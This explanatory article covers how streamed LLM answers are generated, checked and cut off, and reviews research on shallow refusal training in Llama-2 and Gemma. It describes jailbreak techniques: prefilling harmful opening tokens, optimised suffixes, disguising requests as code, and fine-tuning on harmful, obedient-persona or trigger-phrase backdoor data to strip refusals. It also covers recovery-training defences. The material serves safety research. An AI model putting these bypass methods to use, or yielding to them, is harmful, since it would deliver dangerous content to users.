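# Stopping a language model partway through its answer

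## How an answer is generated, checked and shown

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Chat products built on these models usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. To prevent harmful answers, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and screen requests before the model receives them. Both defences sometimes fail, and the model then begins a harmful answer. Stopping the model partway means ending that answer after the model has written the first token but before it has written the last. How much this helps depends on how much of the answer has been written, how much has been checked and how much has been displayed by then.

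### One token at a time

At each step the model takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". In its simplified example, the model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which a setting called temperature can shift toward or away from the likeliest tokens. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 77%. The loop continues until the software draws a special end-of-sequence token or the answer reaches a length limit.

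Write $x$ for the user's prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

In the example, the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34%. The prefix is the part of the answer that already exists at a given step. It appears to the right of the bar in every later factor, so the probability of each later token is conditioned on the tokens already drawn.

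The formula is not special to language models, since the chain rule of probability breaks up any distribution over texts this way, as Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. But language models also generate text in that order, through what Arnon and colleagues call "a sequence of local decisions", which is known as autoregressive generation. The order can make a task much harder. For example, suppose a program has to write down a large number followed by its prime factors. A program that can choose the factors first only has to multiply them, but one that must write the number first then has to factor the number it has written.

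An answer to a dangerous request depends on its opening in the same way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks how to build a bomb and induces the model to begin with "Sure, here's a detailed guide". Harmful instructions are then much more likely to follow, because text that opens like that usually goes on to give the guide, whereas a refusal would have to interrupt the answer.

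In ordinary sampling, a language model cannot roll back an early mistake because each token is irrevocably appended, as *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes. This is a design choice. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) presents a method that redraws an earlier token in light of the one that followed it. Software can also discard a whole draft and start again, but no sampling method can take back text that has reached the reader.

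### Three positions in an unfinished answer

Streaming means sending text to the reader before the answer is complete. By default, OpenAI's programming interface generates the entire output before sending any of it. If a developer turns streaming on, the output arrives in pieces while the model continues generating. In OpenAI's sample, a joke about scientists and atoms arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists". Streaming lets readers start long answers sooner, but they also see the opening before anyone can assess the whole answer. OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate. If a developer requests OpenAI's moderation scores with a streamed answer, the scores arrive only after the full text has been generated.

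*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) uses "release boundary" to mean the point at which text is released to the user. A safety control cannot recall a forbidden passage if it recognises the passage only after the last piece has been released. Three positions in an unfinished answer are therefore worth tracking: the last token generated, the last token checked and the last token released.

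Suppose harm begins at token 48, and the check raises an alarm at token 50, when the model has already generated token 60. If the product shows text as soon as the model writes it, the reader has already received 13 harmful tokens, 48 to 60. The reader receives none of them if the product shows text only after checking it. In general, if harm begins at token $h$ and the last released token is $r$, the leakage is $r - h + 1$ tokens, or zero when $r$ is smaller than $h$. Generating the ten tokens beyond the check takes some computing time, but readers see them only if the product releases text before checking it.

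The number of harmful tokens the reader sees depends on how the checking works. If the checker takes tokens 41 to 50 as one chunk and the product holds all ten until the verdict, the release boundary stays at token 40 and the reader sees no harmful tokens. If the checker instead scores one token at a time and the product releases each token that passes, tokens 48 and 49 might pass, because two tokens of a harmful sentence can look harmless. The checker might not flag the sentence until token 50. By then the reader has seen two harmful tokens, even though every token shown had passed a check.

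Holding back whole chunks also has a limit, as Frost's example shows. Frost's monitor applies fixed text rules, and the sample rule blocks any answer that contains both the word "color" and the word "shape". The text arrives in four chunks. The first is "color", which matches half the rule. The second begins with an "s", which makes the word "colors" and removes the match. The third contains "color" again, this time followed by a space. The fourth is "shape", which completes the pair, so the monitor withholds it. The first three chunks have already been released, including the first half of the forbidden combination. Frost, chief technology officer of the company whose product uses the monitor, says the guarantee covers the chunk that completes a violation and that the monitor cannot recall text released earlier. A much more capable checker would have the same problem with a recipe whose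 early steps look like ordinary chemistry.

Commercial software offers both ways of releasing text. By default, Amazon's Bedrock service buffers one or more chunks and scans them before sending them on, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In its asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks only what comes after the scan finds a problem. OpenAI's guardrail software also completes its checks before any text appears by default, and the company's guide, *Streaming vs Blocking*, warns that in the faster mode "Violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". Chunk size matters in both modes. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* use chunks of 200 tokens, so the entire 60-token example above would fit inside the first chunk.

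How often to check an answer is a separate choice from when to release it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the common schemes by when the guard runs. A token-level guard runs $T$ times for an answer of $T$ tokens, mostly on incomplete sentences. A response-level guard runs once, with the full context, after the model has finished writing. The SentGuard system runs at the end of each sentence and keeps a buffer between the model and the reader, so the model can write the next sentence while the guard checks the current one. The reader should notice little extra delay after the first sentence has cleared.

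### What can end an answer

Three things can stop an answer: the model itself, a separate classifier, or the software that serves the model to users. In Anthropic's interface for its Claude models, each response carries a code for why it ended. The seven codes listed in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* are grouped below by what stopped the answer.

| What stops the answer | Code | Circumstance |
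|---|---|---|
| The model | end_turn | The answer is complete |
| The model | tool_use | The model calls a tool |
| A safety classifier | refusal | The classifier blocks the answer |
| Serving software | max_tokens | The answer reaches the length limit set in the request |
| Serving software | model_context_window_exceeded | The text fills the model's maximum capacity |
| Serving software | stop_sequence | The model writes a string that the developer chose as a stop signal |
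| Serving software | pause_turn | A loop of tool calls on Anthropic's servers reaches its limit |

A language model can abandon a harmful answer only through the tokens it generates next. It can write a refusal, generate the end-of-sequence token, or generate a special token that the software treats as an instruction. Training can raise or lower the probability of each. A classifier works outside that process. It may be a second model that reads the text or a small component that reads the main model's internal state, and it is called a streaming classifier if it scores the answer while it is being written. Classifying a streamed answer is harder than classifying a request. A request is complete when it arrives, as Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) note in *Predict, Don't React*, but a streaming classifier must judge partial text. The serving software can also stop an answer, mostly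 by counting tokens and comparing strings, and most of its stops are unrelated to harm.

The tool_use code concerns agents, which are models whose output includes commands that other software carries out, such as running a program or sending a payment. Stopping the answer does not undo completed actions or take back released text. OpenAI therefore tells developers to review moderation results before they display an answer or act on it.

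### Training methods and measures

Two training methods recur in attempts to make a model stop itself. Both come after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of ordinary text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

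$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The lower the probability the model gives a token, the more that token adds to this sum, and a token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing. At every position, the model receives the correct preceding tokens from the example, even if it would have generated different ones.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled as accepted and the other as rejected. Jurafsky and Martin give the prompt "How can I embezzle money?" The accepted answer calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one begins with fake expense reports. Training shifts probability from answers like the rejected one to answers like the accepted one. The older procedure trains a separate reward model on such pairs and then uses reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, the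 subject of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, uses neither and applies a single loss to the pairs. This loss compares how much training has changed each answer's probability relative to the starting model.

To find out what training changed, researchers compare two models' probabilities for the next token after the same prefix. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible next tokens $a$ it is

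$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "I" (the start of a refusal) and "Sure". The trained model gives them 90% and 10%, and the original gives them 50% each. With logarithms to base two, the divergence of the trained model from the original is about 0.53 bits. The divergence of the original from the trained model is about 0.74 bits, so it is a distance only in a loose sense, since a true distance is the same in both directions. Arnon and colleagues explain that the divergence between two models over whole answers is the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over the prefixes that the first model would produce. Researchers can therefore measure where in an answer two models differ, as Qi and colleagues do with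 models before and after safety training.

A classifier typically gives a text a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. A low threshold catches more harm and catches it earlier, but it also produces more false stops, in which the system cuts off a harmless answer. OpenAI notes that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, and it advises against treating scores as automatic blocking decisions.

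A guard that catches more unsafe answers may also wrongly flag more safe ones. In Yu and colleagues' tests on BeaverTails, a public set of safe and unsafe answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acting as a guard caught 78% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 25% of safe ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged only 6% but caught 56%. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. SentGuard caught 84% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 8% of safe ones, which beat GPT-5.5 on both measures.

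Checking an answer repeatedly as it streams also creates more chances for error, because a single alarm ends the answer. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prefixes and the errors were independent, six checks would stop about 6% of harmless answers and sixty checks about 45%. The total should be lower in practice, because each prefix contains the one before it and errors therefore tend to coincide. Still, an error rate that is acceptable for a single check can be too high for a guard that runs at every token.

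Four questions apply to any method of stopping an answer partway. Is the stop triggered by the model, a classifier or the serving software? How early does it come, relative to the token where the harm begins? Does the product leave the partial answer on the screen, remove it or replace it? What do users lose when the system cuts off a harmless answer?

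## How deep refusal reached in Llama-2 and Gemma

Refusal training relies on the model itself to stop, and a model trained this way nearly always refuses in its first few words. In June 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind examined what such a model does when its answer has already begun as a harmful one. They used two small open models with about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training sets: Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, and Gemma, which Google released in 2024. Both companies have since released newer models, so the numbers below describe an early generation. The study won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and later papers on the subject still use its terms.

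The study's simplest case is a toy example that follows from the product rule for whole answers. Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer to it, with $h_1$ as its first token and $h_{>1}$ as everything after that:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose safety training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives this answer when it writes from the beginning, and a tester who only sends requests and reads replies would call it safe. But once $h_1$ is in place, the model always completes the harmful answer. The sampling software can draw $h_1$ even when it is unlikely, a carefully built prompt can make an agreeable opening more probable, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can insert $h_1$ directly.

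Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow when it changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. Refusal depth is how far into a harmful answer a model can be and still switch to refusing. In the toy case the depth is zero, because a single harmful token removes the refusal. Deep training would keep $p(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$ low for every $k$, so the rest of the harmful answer would remain improbable however much of it was already present.

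### Three measurements on 330 harmful requests

Qi and colleagues tested how close real models come to the toy case using HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only answers that scored 5 as harmful. This strict threshold makes the harmful rates below conservative, and the remaining answers include half-useful ones that scored 4 as well as refusals.

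Qi and colleagues found that the safety-trained version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable". They then had the base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training, continue from the first words of a refusal.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2, harmful answers | Gemma, harmful answers |
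|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the safety-trained models gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama-2) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests. Starting a base model's answer with five or six words of refusal brings its rate most of the way down to these levels. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a writer who begins by declining seldom goes on to comply, and the more completely the opening declines, the less often compliance follows. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only its opening words, but the experiment cannot show whether Meta's or Google's training did this.

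The second measurement looks for traces of the shortcut in the finished models. It required a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests, and the researchers generated these with a copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training they had undone. At each position $k$ they gave the safety-trained model and its base model the same request and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer. They then computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

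$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \parallel p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Safety training changed how the models begin an answer to a dangerous request much more than how they continue one.

This is good evidence about where the training acted, with two reservations. As Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence doesn't show whether a change made the model safer or more dangerous. The decline also isn't specific to safety, since earlier work by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, which Qi and colleagues cite, found that trained and base models converge in the later parts of ordinary answers too. Once a text is well under way, it probably determines much of its own continuation, whatever the subject. Shallow safety training would produce a falling curve,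 but a low value at token 50 does not prove that the model can no longer refuse there.

In the third measurement, Qi and colleagues tested this directly. They placed the first $k$ tokens of the prepared harmful answers at the start of the safety-trained model's own answer, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 grade the result. Llama-2 gave no fully harmful answers without these tokens, but it gave them for 42.1% of the 330 requests with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Gemma's rate rose similarly, from near zero to over 50%.

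About three quarters of Llama-2's rise came within the first five tokens, roughly the length of a short phrase. After that the curve is nearly flat, and the rate slips back to about 48% at 80 and 160 tokens. Most of the model's loss of refusal in this test therefore happened almost immediately, rather than gradually as harmful text accumulated.

Even so, "a few tokens deep" describes an average. After a 40-token harmful opening, Llama-2 did not produce a top-scoring harmful answer to 43% of the requests, either because it returned to refusing or because it wrote something less harmful. The published tables do not compare these figures with the base model's behaviour after the same openings, so they do not show how much of the 43% is due to safety training. The conditions were also unfavourable to Llama-2, because a different model had written the harmful openings and the researchers left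 out the system prompt. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a product normally gives its model, and the researchers omitted it because harmful completions are usually more common without one. A deployed product built on Llama-2 might have done somewhat better.

### Holding the first five tokens in place

If refusals depend on the opening of an answer, further training that disturbs the opening should remove them, and protecting the opening during that training should preserve them. Qi and colleagues tested both predictions by fine-tuning the models again, as a customer might to adapt them to a new task.

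Training Llama-2 on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers raised the share of test requests it answered harmfully from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. The loss was highest on the first few tokens of each training answer, because the safety-trained model gave those tokens very low probability. The largest corrections therefore fell on those tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

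The researchers then altered the loss so that the early tokens could not move far. For each token $y_t$ of a training answer, the new loss multiplies the usual update to the parameters by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before the new training, $p_\theta$ is the model as it changes, and $\beta_t$ sets how strictly training preserves the original probabilities at position $t$. At the start the two models give equal probabilities, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose training then raises a token's probability from 1% to 10%. With $\beta_t = 2$, the weight falls to about 0.02, so further training barely changes that probability. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is still about 0.89. Qi and colleagues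 used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

They compared this loss with ordinary fine-tuning on three kinds of harmful training data. The first was the set of 100 harmful examples. The second taught the model to present itself as absolutely obedient, and the third taught it to comply whenever a request contained a secret trigger phrase.

| Training data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, first five tokens held | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, first five tokens held |
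|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Trigger phrase, when present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

Protecting the first five tokens preserved most refusals after fine-tuning. A control experiment on Llama-2 indicates that this protection comes from constraining the early tokens. With the weak setting of 0.1 on every token, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 86.2%, almost as high as with no protection. The strong setting of 2 on every token held the rate to 0.5%, but it also limited what the model could learn from harmless data. The model still learned to write database queries almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, but it did worse at summarising conversations and failed at mathematics. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved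 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% when only the first five tokens were strongly constrained.

The protection also depends on keeping the first updates small. Every weight begins at 1, so a few large early updates can spoil the opening of the answer before the constraint takes hold. The researchers therefore increased the size of the updates gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, the harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate to 29.1% and the obedient persona raised it to 69.6%. The warm-up alone did not protect against the harmful examples, since ordinary fine-tuning with it still ended at 89.4%.

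All these tests let the model answer from the first token. They strengthen the diagnosis that Llama-2's and Gemma's refusals depended on their openings. They do not give either model any new ability to stop partway through an answer, and a model with a well-protected opening could still fail the depth test. The method is also limited to companies that control the fine-tuning, since anyone who has downloaded a model can train it with whatever loss they like.

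### Recovery examples

To deepen refusal itself, Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples, in which a harmful answer has begun and the model then refuses in plain view. Each one comes from a triplet: a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training text consists of the request, the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and then the refusal. The harmful answer breaks off, often mid-sentence, and the next words are "I cannot fulfill your request." People do not write like that, and a safety-trained model would hardly ever generate such a text itself, so ordinary safety training contains almost none of it. (*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, from 2026, looks for a deeper cause in the way models learn to continue their own text.)

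The training objective has two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training examples and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The first part shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable after $k$ harmful tokens. Those tokens appear only to the right of the bar, as context, so the loss never rewards the model for writing them. The second part discourages the model from changing its ordinary behaviour, using harmless requests $x'$ and the original Llama-2's answers $y'$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives the refusals a fifth of the weight.

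They drew $k$ at random. Half the time it was 0, which produces an ordinary refusal from the first token, and otherwise it was a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely. A fixed depth might teach the model to refuse only at that position. Varying the depth also adds variety to a small dataset, since the same triplet can supply a refusal after three harmful tokens on one pass and after 80 on the next.

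The dataset was small, with only 256 triplets. Most of the requests came from an earlier collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and none of them appeared in the test sets. Llama-2 generated the refusals, and a copy with its safety training removed generated the harmful answers. Each update used 16 recovery examples and 64 harmless ones, and training went through the triplets ten times, for a total of about 160 updates.

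After this training, the share of requests for which Llama-2 completed the harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens already in place. With 40 in place, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, or from about 188 requests to 15. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The divergence doesn't indicate the direction of the change, but the depth test shows that the later predictions had moved towards refusing.

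Recovery training also helped against attacks in which nobody writes the opening for the model. One attack tries many sampling settings on each request and keeps the most harmful answer, so any harmful opening comes from the model's own sampling. It succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests before the training and on 11.3% after. Another attack appends a string of characters, optimised by an automated search, that makes an agreeable opening likely. Its success rate on AdvBench, a second set of harmful requests, fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Qi and colleagues attribute about 30% of that drop to the model refusing outright more often and about 70% to the model recovering after a bad start.

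When a model recovers by refusing partway through an answer, the text it has already written remains. In one published sample, the trained model responds to a request about identity theft with "Sure, I'd be happy to help you with that!" and announces a guide, then declines before giving any of it. That answer is slightly confusing but harmless. In other answers the model may refuse later, and if a product streams text without delay, a model that refuses after 40 harmful tokens has already shown them to the user. Removing them would require a different kind of training, in which the model learns to discard its text and start again.

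Some failures have little to do with depth. An attack that disguises the request as computer code worked on 82.5% of requests before recovery training and 53.5% afterwards. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still raised the recovery-trained model's harmful rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% without recovery training. In Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the study's authors, describes deeper safety training as necessary but not sufficient.

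### How far the trained depth extends

The headline results cover harmful openings of 5 to 40 tokens, all within the training range of 1 to 100. They therefore cannot show whether the model learned to abandon harmful answers in general or only near the beginning. Qi and colleagues came closer to settling this in an additional experiment, where they varied the longest harmful opening used in training and tested each resulting version of Llama-2 at depths of up to 160 tokens. The table gives the rate of harmful completions.

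| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 tokens | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 8.8% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

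Models trained on longer openings of harmful answers could refuse later in an answer. The training also worked beyond the lengths it covered, but less well. The version trained on openings of at most five tokens was nearly always safe at five tokens, but at 40 it completed 41.8% of the harmful answers, not much better than the original model. Training on openings of up to 25 tokens still cut harmful completions by about half at 160 tokens.

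The main model was trained on up to 100 tokens, and its longest test went only 60 tokens past that range. The rate in that test, 6.7%, was already the highest in its row. A detailed harmful answer can run to thousands of tokens, and the study does not show what the model would do at token 500. Later measurements give reason for caution. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that a newer Gemma model with recovery training refused only 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that protection in Llama and Qwen3 models also eventually declined with depth.

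The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Qi and colleagues picked Llama-2 and Gemma because they considered their safety training the closest to that of the leading commercial models of the time, but they did not test how deep refusal reached in any commercial model. They gave recovery training only to Llama-2. Meta had not published its safety training pipeline, so they had to add the recovery examples on top of a finished model, which they call inherently sub-optimal. Mixing such examples into safety training from the start might work better, and a larger model might generalise further from them, but the experiment does not show either. The grading is another limitation. One model graded every answer against one threshold, so an answer that moved from a score of 5 to a score of 4 would count as a full success for the training.

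Recovery training slightly reduced Llama-2's measured usefulness. Qi and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a test in which an automated judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama-2 won 51.8% of these comparisons before recovery training and 49.5% after it. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by 0.2 to 1.3 points, some up and some down. The win rate was 50.9% when the harmful openings used in training were at most five tokens long, and it fell slightly with each increase in that maximum. Raising the share of safety examples with a harmful opening from a quarter to all cut harmful completions at 160 tokens from 14.8% to 5.2%, but also lowered the win rate from 51.2% to 48.7%.

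None of these tests measures false stops, in which a model abandons a harmless answer, such as one about household poisons. A benchmark of mathematics problems would not reveal them. Zhang and colleagues did check recovery-trained models for needless refusals. The newer Gemma refused 12.8% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, slightly fewer than the 14.0% it refused without the training, but Llama-2 became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

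## Why refusal training concentrates on the opening tokens

Recovery examples push refusal further into an answer, but they don't explain why ordinary safety training keeps it so close to the start. This happens even though developers train models on whole refusals and the loss counts every token. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (June 2026), Bochen Lyu and colleagues proposed that once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict most of what follows, so the later tokens barely change the model during training.

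### The training signal from a predictable token

At each step a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If $y$ is the correct token, the loss is $-\log p_y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

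A negative gradient means that training raises the logit, and its size measures how hard training pushes. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, the gradient is −0.9. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is −0.01, so the push is 90 times weaker.

Suppose a refusal has 50 tokens. The base model gives the first token a probability of 0.1, because it would usually start by answering, and gives each of the other 49 a probability of 0.99. The first token's gradient has a size of 0.9, while the sizes of the other 49 gradients add up to 0.49.

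Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for every text and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model is nearly certain of each token that actually comes next:

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Computer code comes close to this, since its grammar leaves few choices once a line has begun. Any finite text satisfies the definition if $t_c$ lies past its end, so the explanation works only if $t_c$ falls within the first few words of a refusal.

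The proof first limits how much the next-token probabilities can change when the logits change. Let $A_t$ be the matrix of these responses at position $t$. After $t_c$, the sum of its squared entries is below $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the square root of that sum, which measures the overall size of the matrix, is below about 0.14. The parameters affect the probabilities only through the logits, so a small parameter update barely changes the predictions at positions after $t_c$.

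The rest of the proof covers repeated updates. The first update leaves the late tokens almost as predictable as before, so the second is also weak there, and the same reasoning applies to each later update. According to the theorem, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation therefore change a model near the start of its answers and leave its later predictions close to the base model's.

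This holds only when training moves the parameters a limited distance in total. The theorem caps the size of each update, and the cap shrinks as the number of updates grows. The theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that training succeeds at the early positions.

Supervised training on ordinary refusals never shows the model how to switch to a refusal after a harmful opening, and this simpler cause may matter as much. Recovery examples do show this, and the same arithmetic suggests why a few hundred of them had such a large effect. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1% after 40 harmful tokens, the gradient on that word's logit is −0.99, however late the word comes.

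### Probabilities near one half

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They reused the 256 triplets from the original recovery training and recorded the probability each model gave to each token of the refusals and the harmful answers. For both kinds of answer, the average rose sharply after the first few positions but settled near 0.5 rather than 1. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where several wordings would work, and treat the result as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

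The gap matters for the proof because at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the limit on the squared entries of $A_t$ is 1. No probability distribution reaches 1, so the limit excludes none. In the 50-token example, later tokens with a probability of 0.5 would each have a gradient of −0.5. Together, the 49 gradients would total 24.5 in magnitude, about 27 times the first token's contribution.

But many of these pushes cancel. Suppose that after "I cannot" the base model assigns "help" and "assist" a probability of 50% each, and the training refusals use each word half the time. An example with "help" raises the logit for "help", and an example with "assist" lowers it by the same amount, so the average change is zero. In general, the average gradient on a token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus the token's frequency at that point in the training data.

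The explanation can therefore hold even with probabilities near 0.5, provided that the base model's refusals resemble those in the training data after the opening tokens. The theorem does not cover this version of the explanation, and the resemblance is unlikely to be exact. A model could still learn its developer's preferred wording from training on later tokens, with little effect on whether it refuses.

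Lyu and colleagues also found that harmful text can replace a refusal well after the refusal has begun, so a safe opening does not guarantee a safe answer.

### Position, predictability or the final score

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2025) attributes this concentration to token position itself. On this account, the signal from a later token is weaker because it passes through a longer chain of dependencies. Early tokens also feed into every later prediction, so the computations behind them receive corrections from many terms of the loss, while the last token receives corrections only from its own. Safety training therefore changes the opening thoroughly but the rest only partly, which the paper calls incomplete learning.

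One difficulty is that a loss term at token 80 updates the same weights as one at token 1, so it isn't obvious that late tokens must learn less. Bach and colleagues plot how much the trained and base models differ at each position, rather than the size of the gradients. In Llama-3.1-8B, the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on, as we would expect under any of these accounts.

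Their other measure counts base-favoured tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the safety-trained model. Harmful contexts had about 45 of these at the first positions and 35 from position 15 onward, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Bach and colleagues read them as signs of unfinished training. But a token that safety training has successfully suppressed is also base-favoured by definition, and most of the tokens they found were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts also compare a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model, so the version change may account for some of the difference.

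In a further experiment, Bach and colleagues ran the base model and the safety-trained model at each step. They lowered the logit of every token that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did, in proportion to the gap between the two. This exaggerated whatever safety training had changed. When Llama-3.1-8B's answer already began with four tokens of agreement, the rate of harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Safety training had evidently moved the later predictions in a useful direction, but not far enough to produce a refusal.

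The two explanations imply different gradients for a late token to which the model assigns low probability. The gradient should be strong if predictability determines the signal, but weak if position does. Recovery examples contain such tokens. Llama-2 gained strong protection late in an answer only when some of its examples extended that far, which supports the predictability explanation. A cleaner test would compare gradient sizes at early and late positions for tokens with equal probability.

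A third explanation concerns reinforcement learning, where a judge scores the model's complete answers. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, writes $h_t$ for the harm score to expect after the first $t$ tokens. The training signal at position $t$ is

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

The covariance is zero if every possible next token leads to the same expected harm. Suppose a model opens with "I cannot" half the time and "Sure" the other half, and the opening settles the outcome. The expected harm starts at 0.5 and jumps to 0 or 1 after the opening. Later tokens don't change it, so they receive no signal. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position that still affects the score.

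Real models probably have no sharp horizon, since Llama-2 often avoided a fully harmful answer even after a long harmful opening. Young also proves a milder result, that the signal at each position shrinks as that position's influence on the score decreases.

On this account, whether training can reward a late refusal depends on the judge's scoring rule. A late refusal gains nothing if the judge gives the worst score to any answer containing harmful text, but training can reward it if the judge gives credit for stopping. Predictability or position alone would give no reason to expect the scoring rule to matter.

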